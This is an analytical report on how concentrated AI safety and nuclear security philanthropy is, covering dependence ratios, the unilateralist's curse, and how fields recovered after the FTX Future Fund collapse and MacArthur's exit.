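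The index also counts each funder as a separate judge, although some people judge for several funders. The writer Scott Alexander has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and now does so for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund and is also a Lightcone evaluator. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. An applicant who makes a bad impression on one of them could lose a chance at more than one funder. Conversely, the index counts Longview and Astralis as single funders although each moves money for many donors. This barely affects the index, because one large share accounts for nearly all of its value.

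### How the boundary changes the answer

Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 implies that AI safety and security received $450–750 million in 2024, six to nine times the $80 million in the calculation for 2023.

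One year of growth cannot explain the gap. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million under its broader definition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, the Long-Term Future Fund at most $6 million, and Longview less than $30 million. These add up to about $245 million, so at least $200 million of the implied total has no obvious source.

The two counts measure different things. The estimate for 2023 covers grants from the major funds for research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, but excludes work on bias, privacy or jobs. It also omits smaller funds and most individual gifts. Separate guesses for those funds and gifts, and for universities, company grant programmes and in-house company teams, would add about $65 million, much of it not philanthropic. Coefficient Giving counted "AI safety and security", which could cover a good deal of policy and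 cybersecurity work, and did not itemise its estimate. It may also have rounded the ratio generously.

The choice has a large effect on the index for 2024. Using the four named funders, Coefficient Giving's share is 69% and there are 1.9 effective funders. Using its own implied total, $168 million is between 22% and 37% of the field. The effective number could then be as high as 7 at the bottom of the range and 20 at the top, if the rest of the money came from many small donors. (The $168 million may exclude some policy grants, in which case the true share is higher.)

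The narrow figure deserves more trust for now because its contents are known. Some money does come from outside the usual funders. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for dialogues between scientists on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute made $7 million of grants in 2025 that Manifund left out of its table. But it would take many grants of this size to fill a $200 million gap. The narrow figure is also more relevant to a researcher on catastrophic risk, since a foundation that funds work on online fraud is unlikely to replace her grant.

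### Single organisations

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, which is enough for an outsider to estimate Epoch AI's dependence ratio. From June 2022 to October 2026, Coefficient Giving and its predecessor gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts, or 96%. Tallinn, directly and through his fund, gave about 2.5%. In 2025, when it made none of its very large payments, Coefficient Giving's share was 86%.

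Those figures leave out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size, and contracts with customers such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union's AI Office. Including the contracts could substantially lower the share that comes from a single funder. But Epoch AI states that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so even if contracts brought in almost half of its income, that funder would still supply about 48%.

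FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, is an example of how little a list of supporters can reveal about the concentration of funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters for 2025. A copy of Coefficient Giving's grant record in Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a grant to FAR.AI of $28.675 million over three years, dated September 2025. If the total of over $30 million includes the whole grant, Coefficient Giving supplied up to 96% of the total. If FAR.AI counted only the first of three equal instalments, the figure would be about 32%. The announcement uses the word "commitments", which makes the higher figure more likely.

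| Organisation | Money counted | Share from largest funder |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Listed gifts, 2022 to October 2026 | 96% |
| FAR.AI | Commitments made in 2025 | up to 96% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Main round of 2026 | 54% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Income in 2022 | about 40% |
| BlueDot Impact | All money raised by September 2026 | at least 36% |

BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has raised $71 million, including one Coefficient Giving grant of $25.6 million. Coefficient Giving has since given it more money to take over a programme of career grants, so Coefficient Giving's share of BlueDot's funding is at least 36%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made the most progress in reducing its dependence on a single donor. Tallinn was its only donor in 2025, and his share fell to 54% when Moskovitz began contributing. But many of the fund's grantees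 already relied on Moskovitz's money, so his contribution may have made their own funding more concentrated.

This calculation isn't possible for most organisations. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025, and quotes Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, as agreeing that infrastructure like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That suggests a high ratio, but calculating it would require Redwood's full income. The five organisations were chosen because they disclose some information, so they don't show how many others are close to 100%.

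### Coefficient Giving on its own share

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, acknowledged the problem in its 2025 appeal for more funders. It called its and Good Ventures' combined part of AI safety philanthropy a "concentrated share" and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants in that area in the meantime.

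Coefficient Giving reported that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Having varied funders matters most in policy work, where a conservative group gains credibility from conservative donors and a group working on European law gains it from European donors. Good Ventures also declines to fund some groups that Coefficient Giving thinks are worthwhile.

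If a grantee will take no more than half its income from Coefficient Giving, each extra dollar from someone else lets it accept one more from Coefficient Giving. In general, a limit of c allows c ÷ (1 − c) dollars for each outside dollar, so a limit of one third allows 50 cents. If a grantee already at the one-half limit loses $1 million of outside money, it also has to give up $1 million from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI is far from meeting such a limit, having received about $22 from Coefficient Giving for every dollar of listed gifts from others.

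Coefficient Giving made these admissions in an appeal to donors with at least $250,000 a year to give, whom it was offering to advise. It told them it could usually find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving had a reason to emphasise how much it needed other donors, but its staff say similar things in less promotional settings. Muehlhauser (2026) was recruiting for Coefficient Giving in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* when a reader asked why good organisations still lacked money. He answered in part that they were trying to diversify their funding and that money from other funders was scarcer.

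### Whether concentration is harmful

Critics compare the field's funding to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. They propose testing whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main funder if the current one left, which is a better test than counting funders. The field did not meet this test in 2025. Spread evenly, Coefficient Giving's latest grants to Redwood, Epoch AI and FAR.AI come to about $67 million a year. Longview, the second-largest funder in 2025, directed about $60 million to all of its AI grantees that year. If Longview reaches $200 million in 2026, it could replace those grants by diverting about a third of that money from its other work.

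The critics say this dependence changes behaviour well before anybody loses a grant. Organisations ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving will think of a plan. One grant officer's judgement, made under great uncertainty, can decide whether an organisation survives. Faster procedures may have given individual judgement more weight, since Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Colleagues in one institution also tend to share blind spots. If a scandal or a fall in asset prices hit the main donor, as happened to the crypto exchange FTX and its charitable fund in 2022, many grantees would suffer at once.

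On this view, two funders of Coefficient Giving's present size would be better than one twice as large. One prominent advocate runs a firm that advises wealthy donors, and he also manages a small fund of his own. Both could gain if donors spread their money more widely, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. His interest is a reason to examine the objections closely, though it does not make the arithmetic wrong.

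The most practical objection is that few people know how to make these grants. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year, and says it often hires fewer people than it planned. Manifund counts about 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety at the funders in its table, excluding part-time evaluators. Coefficient Giving employs 75 of them, or 54%, which is the same as its expected share of 2026 funding. A rival of equal size would probably have to recruit many of these people, which would split the existing expertise between two funders without adding to it.

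Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was so severe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if they do this well, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if they do it badly, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that those evaluators mostly respond to applications, while his team increasingly works out which organisations are missing and finds people to start them, which takes far longer. He also said that extra money might do some good at an organisation without meeting Coefficient Giving's standard. One possible compromise is for other donors to handle more of the ordinary renewals, where experience matters less.

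Having several funders also creates more work for applicants. According to *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database meant to solve the problem, applicants answer the same questions on five slightly different forms, and an outsider cannot tell whether a project already has all the money it needs. Two funders may each pay for the same work without knowing it. These problems are fairly easy to reduce, and Lightcone Commons already imports applications from other funders.

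A subtler objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded if just one of them misjudges it. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, independently of the others. With n funders, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one funder, 23% for five and 54% for fifteen. This is a serious worry in AI safety, because research meant to reduce danger can also help companies build more capable systems.

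The critics answer that the curse is a reason to prefer a few professional funders to a crowd of amateurs, but not a reason to have only one. They expect fewer than fifteen large new funders. The usual remedies are for funders to share information and to hold back when most of their peers think a project harmful. If five funders with the same 5% error rate acted only when a majority approved, the chance of funding the harmful project would drop to about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single funder. A lone funder has no peers to consult, and the long argument over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows that a dominant funder can make a grant that others in the field consider harmful.

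A majority rule adds safety but removes the main benefit of having several funders, which is that an unusual project can survive rejection by most of them. Applying the rule only to projects with a plausible risk of serious harm would keep more of that benefit, although funders would then have to agree on which projects those were. Both the curse and the benefit shrink if the funders think alike, and five foundations that hired from the same circle would make many of the same mistakes. Advocates of new funders accept this point and suggest recruiting from outside effective altruism, for instance among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

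Smith cites an estimate that public share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for that money. A concentration index that credits each dollar to its original donor would then fall sharply, because dozens of Anthropic employees would count separately. But if most of them followed Coefficient Giving's advice, a researcher it had turned down would have little more chance of a grant than before. To detect this, someone would have to recalculate the index, crediting each dollar to whoever chose the grant.

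## What happens when a large donor withdraws

A donor's share of a field's income shows how much the field could lose, but not whether anyone would make up the loss. Outsiders can find that out when a large donor leaves, as two have done recently. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, ending its support for AI safety researchers without warning. The MacArthur Foundation took about three years to leave nuclear security, a field that works on a global catastrophic risk.

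### The replacement test

The simplest test compares what the other donors gave before and after the departure:

Replacement rate = (A − B) ÷ L

The replacement rate is (A − B) / L, where L is the amount the departing donor gave each year, B is the total that all other donors gave in the last year before the withdrawal was announced, and A is the total they gave in a later year chosen in advance. Suppose a donor who gives $10 million a year leaves a field that gets $20 million a year from everyone else. If the others are giving $26 million two years later, the replacement rate is 60%. A negative rate would mean that the other donors' total giving had fallen too.

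The time limit for counting replacement funding matters because an institute with six months of reserves gets no help from money that arrives in the third year, and a fast-growing field will eventually replace almost any donor's funding. One year is a sensible limit for a sudden collapse, and two years for an exit announced well ahead.

The rate can reach 100% even if every old grantee closes, because new money may go to new organisations. The test must therefore also count the organisations that closed and the staff who left the field over the same period. An outsider would need records of what the donor actually paid, not just promised, along with grantees' accounts and staff lists from before and after the withdrawal, including the accounts of grantees that closed.

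A low dependence ratio does not guarantee an easy recovery. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) surveyed American foundations and non-profits about the end of funding relationships. About 70% of the non-profits said they had not regarded any one foundation's money as critical, yet about 80% changed their programmes after a foundation left, and more than 60% cut or ended some programmes. Some non-profits found general operating support, which pays for rent and salaries, hard to replace. Of the foundations, 64% said they had helped grantees build their capacity during the exit, but only 6% of the non-profits said so.

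These percentages come from a survey sent to 407 members of one association. Only 43 completed it, and only 18 of those were non-profits that had lost a funder through an exit or a change of strategy. Organisations that had closed could not reply, so the survey probably understates the worst outcomes. Behrens and Gordillo also report that foundations seldom evaluate their exits, which is one reason the evidence is so thin.

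### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. It had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and about $32 million by August. For about half a year, it gave at a faster rate than Open Philanthropy did in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave $46 million over the full year.

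The largest of the better-known grants was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit, to build a research tool called Elicit. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for work on the theory of alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. A training programme called ML Safety Scholars received $490,000, and AI Impacts, a research group, received $250,000 to survey experts on when AI will exceed human performance.

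FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut down. Some grants it had promised may never have been paid, in which case the $32 million figure is too high. Many recipients of money paid after 11 August also had to return it. The standard measures of concentration don't account for this risk, since they count a dollar from an unstable company the same as a dollar from an endowment. If the fund had given the same $32 million in 2023, the effective number of funders that year would have been 3.1 instead of 2.1, and the field would have looked more secure even though the added money came from its least secure donor.

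Other philanthropists replaced perhaps half of the money within about a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $18 million to all causes in 2022 and $30 million to AI safety alone in 2023, an increase of at least $12 million. The 2023 figure includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme also funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Manifund started a regranting programme with about $2 million, and the Foresight Institute committed a little over $1 million. The increase and these two sums total about $15 million, or 47% of what the FTX fund had given.

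That rate could be too high or too low. The fund gave its $32 million in about six months, and if it had kept up that pace for a year, the same $15 million would have replaced only 24%. Some of the new programmes' money came from people who already supported the field, and Tallinn might have given more in 2023 anyway. The calculation also leaves out any change in Open Philanthropy's giving. According to a July 2023 projection, the main funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety than in 2022, although other observers thought it underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending.

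Including three sources of company and government money raises the replacement rate to about 133%. Late in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced its fund of over $10 million, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, but Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that, so the public contribution was about $7.5 million a year. Researchers received little of the companies' money before 2024, however, so someone who lost a grant in November 2022 could not have lived on it.

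Two new schemes, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received about 600 and 500 applications respectively, and each funded a fairly small proportion. By mid-2023 people in the field were saying that alignment grantmakers, who had for years lacked good projects, now lacked money. Open Philanthropy still had money, but in September 2023 only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked primarily on technical AI safety. Another donor's wealth gives stranded grantees limited protection if that donor cannot assess them in time.

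AI Impacts seems to have come through FTX's collapse well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $341,000 in 2023, more than it had received from FTX's fund, although the FTX grant was for one survey. Closures are a poor measure of the damage elsewhere, because much of the FTX money paid for surveys, courses and prizes. When such a project loses its funding, the work does not happen, but no organisation closes. People had also made plans around grants they expected to receive. One estimate is that the collapse reduced the funding effective altruists had been counting on, across all causes, by several hundred million dollars a year.

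By 2025 the lost money was small compared with the field's other funding. Coefficient Giving's public lists for that year add up to $409 million, about thirteen times what the FTX fund gave to AI safety. The field easily passed the test with a three-year limit, but it did so by relying more on its largest funder, whose share rose from 57% in 2023 to 72%.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had funded work on reducing nuclear risks since the 1980s. Estimates of its share of the field's philanthropic funding range from about a third to nearly 60%. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put the field's total philanthropic funding at about $47 million a year and MacArthur's average contribution between 2014 and 2020 at about $15 million, or 32%. Three months later, *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*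 (2022), an opinion article that Toma co-wrote for The Chronicle of Philanthropy, put MacArthur's share at nearly 60% for 2021. MacArthur's own estimate was around 45%.

Most of the difference probably comes from the denominator. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists totals that fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. Sixty per cent of $27.2 million is $16 million, close to what MacArthur had usually given. Its share therefore rose because the other donors appear to have given less, though the totals for the latest years may simply have been incomplete. An opinion article in The Hill names seven foundations that had apparently lost faith in the field before MacArthur did, among them Ford, Rockefeller and Hewlett. (The list is not fully reliable. It includes the Skoll Foundation, which was still making nuclear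 grants in 2024.)

MacArthur's time-limited "Big Bet" aimed to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. A review found no "clear line of sight" from the strategy to its goals. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, the foundation told grantees in February 2021 that it would withdraw. The decision surprised them, and several objected that arms control takes decades. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why MacArthur had not simply chosen a more achievable nuclear goal.

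MacArthur's withdrawal was orderly, and its grantees had a transition period that FTX's grantees did not. MacArthur set aside about $30 million for a three-year "capstone" and made its final grants in 2022, for projects that would finish in 2024. Nearly $13 million of that money was flexible support to give ten "anchor" organisations time to find other donors.

Two forecasts suggested that other donors would fill about half of the gap or more. Longview Philanthropy had said it expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, so Toma expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year once the capstone ended, which implies a replacement rate of 67%. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* put the shortfall at over $7 million even after Longview's entry, which implies a rate of at most 53%. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had helped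 pay for Toma's report because it wanted to know whether any important organisation was in danger. If none was, the money could do more good elsewhere.

Toma predicted, with "very high confidence", a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts, and pointed out that some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders. She headed a network of peace and security donors, so she knew the field's finances well, but she was also appealing for new donors.

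The best evidence on what followed is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten anchor organisations had tried to raise money, and nearly half had secured some replacement funding. Most worried that they could not continue as before, a couple described a crisis, and a couple felt confident. A few grantees in a separate programme for newcomers reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

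The evaluators rated the support for anchor organisations as "good progress"; the next-highest rating they gave was "mixed". But they counted any amount of new money as replacement, so a group that lost $500,000 and raised $20,000 would have counted as a success. They also finished their interviews before most organisations had spent a full year without MacArthur funding. The evaluation supports the modest conclusion that the field survived the first stage of the withdrawal with fewer resources. It does not give a replacement rate or the number of closures or jobs lost.

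New donors arrived slowly. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which had become the largest private funder of nuclear work, formed a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) put the initial support at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, and noted that funding for the field had "dwindled".

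If the members spread the full amount over two years and all of it except Carnegie's part was new, the consortium added about $3 million a year, or 21% of what MacArthur had given. Separate grants from members would raise both figures.

| Departure and money counted as replacement | Lost per year | Replaced per year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX, other philanthropists in 2023 | $32m | $15m | 47% |
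| FTX, also counting companies and government | $32m | $43m | 133% |
| MacArthur, Toma's forecast | $15m | $10m | 67% |
| MacArthur, Founders Pledge's forecast | $15m | under $8m | under 53% |
| MacArthur, new donors in the 2025 consortium only | $15m | $3m | 21% |

The first open call drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists twelve winners, about one in forty applicants, which share $5.44 million. The number of applicants is partly due to the call being open worldwide, and many of them may never have received anything from MacArthur. All twelve awards are for specific projects, so they are a poor substitute for the flexible money that had paid the anchor organisations' ordinary costs.

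### Could another funder replace the largest?

What happens to an organisation when its largest donor withdraws depends as much on the organisation's reserves and what the donor paid for as on the donor's share of its funding.

In 2021, the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported a budget of $1.6 million and 11.5 full-time staff. MacArthur provided $400,000 of its income, or 25%, which paid for about three people at the association's average cost per employee. Several foundations could easily afford that amount, but a project grant of the same size would have brought new work and left less for existing salaries than MacArthur's general-support grant did. The association said it had a plan to find the money and asked readers to donate.

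Urgent appeals to donors are weak evidence that an organisation is in danger. In July 2021 John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about losing MacArthur's funding (Tierney 2021, *‘A big blow’*). By 2024 he was telling Inside Philanthropy that the centre was "very stable" and would adjust. In the same article, Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called MacArthur's exit disruptive. Both organisations had three years' notice, so notice alone cannot explain the difference. Tierney's centre may have had a broader base of donors, or he may have been reassuring the ones he had.

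The Long-Term Future Fund is a closer parallel for AI safety, because its largest donor withdrew to make it more independent. In 2022 about 40% of the fund's income came from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. The following year Open Philanthropy decided to replace its direct funding with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, until early 2024. The fund's chair, an Open Philanthropy employee, also arranged to step down. In September 2023 the fund reported a shortfall of $450,000 a month for the next six months.

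The fund's managers hoped to give out $8.4 million across all causes in 2024. Its AI safety grants, counting those of its successor, fell from about $4.3 million in 2023 to $1.2 million in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new management and other changes rather than the donor's withdrawal. The fund had become formally independent of its main backer, but small donors do not seem to have replaced the lost money.

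The Future of Life Institute is in the opposite position. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about fourteen times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. The institute could run for many years without another such donor, even though its dependence ratio for 2021 must have been close to 100%, which would normally suggest great weakness. As with an endowed chair, the donor gave up most of their power over the institute along with the money. The institute's main financial risks come from how it invests the money.

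The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also received large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Outsiders cannot tell whether another funder would replace the anonymous donor, because they do not know who the donor is or whether the same person gives to the institute in other ways. For an organisation that relies partly on windfalls, it is more useful to know how many months it could operate without further gifts.

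Secure funding does not guarantee survival either. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 but closed in 2024, for reasons related more to its university than to its donors.

### Donors who think alike

Both departures are poor guides to what would happen if Coefficient Giving withdrew. When a donor with share s leaves, the remaining donors must multiply their giving by 1 ÷ (1 − s) to restore the total. That multiple is about 1.5 for MacArthur's 32% share, 3.6 for Coefficient Giving's 72% share in 2025, and about 2.2 for Coefficient Giving's forecast share in 2026. A field that half-recovered from losing a donor of MacArthur's size might do far worse after losing one of Coefficient Giving's size, since even generous donors rarely triple their budgets within a year. Two departures are also too few to support a general rule, and they differed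 in notice, cause and field.

A high replacement rate can also hide a loss of variety among funders. Of the $15 million that philanthropists added to AI safety in 2023, at least $12 million came through Tallinn's fund and its sister programme, so the increase did very little for a researcher whose ideas Tallinn's evaluators disliked. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on the end of the world, argued in 2024 that existential-risk research has so few funders that they have an outsized influence over it. He wants traditional foundations to enter the field because he expects scholars otherwise to gravitate towards billionaires and avoid criticising them. That may be hard to achieve, since the funders leaving the nuclear field were traditional foundations.

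Whether a new donor adds independence depends on who already funds the field. Longview backed ten of the consortium's twelve projects, and in 2025 it was also the second-largest funder of AI safety. It probably widened the range of opinion among nuclear donors, because its concern with global catastrophe makes it somewhat different from the older nuclear foundations. It adds less in AI safety, where most large funders already share that concern. Its ties to Carnegie Corporation of New York also limit the gain among nuclear donors. Carl Robichaud, who directs nuclear weapons policy at Longview, was previously Carnegie's nuclear programme officer, and Carnegie lists six of the twelve projects as jointly backed by the two funders.

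Most of the new money that AI safety received from outside its usual donors in 2023 came from AI companies, so a researcher who relied on it would have depended on those companies instead of the usual donors.

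## Money and access from AI companies and governments

By one rough estimate, AI companies and governments paid for about a third of AI safety research in 2023, mostly through the salaries of the companies' own safety staff. Adding this money to the concentration index doubles the effective number of funders. But researchers on a company's payroll answer to their employer. Researchers elsewhere often need a company's permission to study its models, a form of dependence that lists of grants don't include.

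### A wider index for 2023

The estimate covers safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a small London company. It multiplies a guess at each team's size by about twice the typical salary, to allow for taxes, offices and computing. The result is $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19–54 million. Public and university money adds about $11 million, of which $10 million is one year of the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe AI. If the four companies spent equal amounts, the index is:

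(46² + 30² + 4.3² + 4 × 8² + 11²) ÷ 123.3² = 0.22

That is 4.5 effective funders, compared with 2.1 for the three philanthropic funders alone, and Open Philanthropy's share falls from 57% to 37%.

Splitting the company money equally makes little difference to the effective number of funders. Attributing the largest share to Anthropic, as the guesses about team size imply, lowers it to 4.4. Tracing money back to its original donor matters more, because Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the National Science Foundation's programme and part of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Counting those sums, about $4.5 million, as Open Philanthropy's leaves 4.0 effective funders.

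The university figure is the weakest, a cautious guess of $1 million from a range of $0.2 million to $64 million. The top of the range includes work only loosely related to catastrophic risk. If the true figure was $64 million and came from many small sources, the effective number of funders would have been about 10. But some university groups depend on the same philanthropic money as the non-profits. In 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

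The wider index is a reasonable guide to how much of the field's work would have continued without Open Philanthropy, but it greatly overstates how much choice a researcher has. If an engineer's managers at Anthropic reject her project, she cannot take it to the other funders in the calculation and keep her job. Anthropic pays her whole salary, so her own dependence ratio is 100%, and the company can also decide whether she may publish. About a quarter of the money in the wider calculation pays for people in her position.

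Emerson's point about alternatives partly supports the wider index. A researcher whom the philanthropists turn down may be able to get a job at a company, and a company researcher who disagrees with her employer may be able to leave for a non-profit, as Paul Christiano left OpenAI. These options give researchers some bargaining power, but they protect a line of research only if the new employer wants it too. A company is unlikely to hire someone to show that its own safety plan will fail.

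A narrower calculation, which counts only money that outside researchers could apply for and credits each dollar to its original donor, gives 2.4 effective funders for 2023. The number would have been 3.3 if the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's grant programme for outside researchers had each paid out their roughly $10 million that year. Company money can therefore give outside researchers more choice of funders, but the companies spent most of their 2023 safety money internally.

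| Calculation | Total | Largest share | Index | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, three philanthropic funders | $80m | 57% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2023, with company teams and public money | $123m | 37% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 2023, the same by original donor | $123m | 41% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 2023, by original donor, without company teams | $91m | 55% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2025, philanthropic funders | $566m | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
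| 2025, with company teams | $614m | 67% | 0.46 | 2.2 |

### Company teams since 2023

A count from September 2025 lists 95 technical safety staff at the same four companies, including 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. The guesses behind the 2023 estimate ranged from 25 to 95, so the teams had probably grown. At the earlier cost per person, 95 staff would cost about $50 million a year. Adding that to the 2025 philanthropic total raises the effective number of funders only from 1.8 to 2.2, because Coefficient Giving's grants grew much faster than the estimated cost of the teams. The four companies would have had to spend about $415 million to bring the number back to 4.5.

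AI companies may have spent well over $50 million, because the estimated cost per person is based partly on the accounts of non-profits, and a company with its own data centres can give a safety team far more computing power than a non-profit could afford. The staff counts are also uncertain, since their compiler relied on web searches and guesswork. They list 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there put the number at 18. They include policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, and they omit people who do safety research at organisations not labelled as safety organisations.

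About 10% of the roughly 1,100 people in the whole count work for large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), and about 12% work for British, American or European Union government bodies. The largest employer on the list, with 75 people, is the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests AI models and funds research. Its staff don't need a philanthropist's approval, but they work for a government department, and a new minister could change their priorities.

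Headcounts probably understate the companies' role in the research. OpenAI did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and Anthropic has made major contributions to interpretability. Counting papers would credit this work more fairly, but it would miss research the companies kept private. It would also require a rule for dividing credit for papers that company and university researchers wrote together.

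### Who chooses the projects

Some funds combine money from companies, philanthropists and governments. A researcher's intellectual independence depends more on which contributor chooses the projects than on how many contributors there are.

The National Science Foundation's programme combined private money with selection by a public agency. The agency normally sends proposals to outside scientists for review and then makes its own decision. Universities and American non-profits could apply, so a group such as Redwood Research could have competed with computer science departments. A donor that helps to choose the research questions still has some influence over a field, even if it never sees an application. Open Philanthropy's $5 million may have had this effect, since the call for proposals covered ways to make AI systems safe in unexpected situations and to interpret their internal logic,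 both of which Open Philanthropy already supported.

The AI Safety Fund no longer has an outside intermediary between the AI companies and the researchers it funds. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own Frontier Model Forum then began to manage the fund directly. Measures of financial concentration do not capture this change, because the fund's backers stayed the same. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent problems in AI safety and security. This may well be a sensible use of a small fund, but it leaves less room for researchers who think the companies have misunderstood the problem.

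The fund's grants show some evidence of breadth. Its second group of grantees, 11 chosen from over 100 proposals, received more than $5 million. They include the universities of Toronto and Illinois, Morgan State (a historically Black university in Baltimore), and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Several of these projects could produce results that embarrass a model's developer. Comparing the rejected proposals with the successful ones would be a better test, but only the fund's managers can do that.

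The Alignment Project, created by the UK AI Security Institute, keeps its company donor furthest from the grant decisions. In February 2026 OpenAI gave it $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) through the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. The project's fund holds more than £27 million, so OpenAI's share is at most 21%, and the project could continue on a smaller scale without it. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of projects that can receive funding.

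The timing makes this claim fairly credible for the first round. The institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals by 19 February, the announcement date given by Business Today. OpenAI's money could fund from 5 more of them at £1 million each to about 110 more at £50,000 each. Later rounds are less certain, because an institute that hopes for a second gift has a reason to please the donor. The institute also needs companies such as OpenAI to cooperate so that it can test their models before release. If it published its reviewers' names and its rules on what donors may see, outsiders could check whether the gift gave OpenAI any say.

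| Fund | Private or company money | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation programme | 25% from Open Philanthropy | The agency |
| AI Safety Fund | All of it, from four companies and four philanthropic backers | Its managers: the Meridian Institute at first, now the Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | Up to 21% from OpenAI, plus other backers | The UK AI Security Institute |

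### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these funds. It is the non-profit that controls OpenAI (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). In its tax filing for 2025, the foundation valued its stake in the company at about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had begun that year with about $14 million. It now has more assets than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

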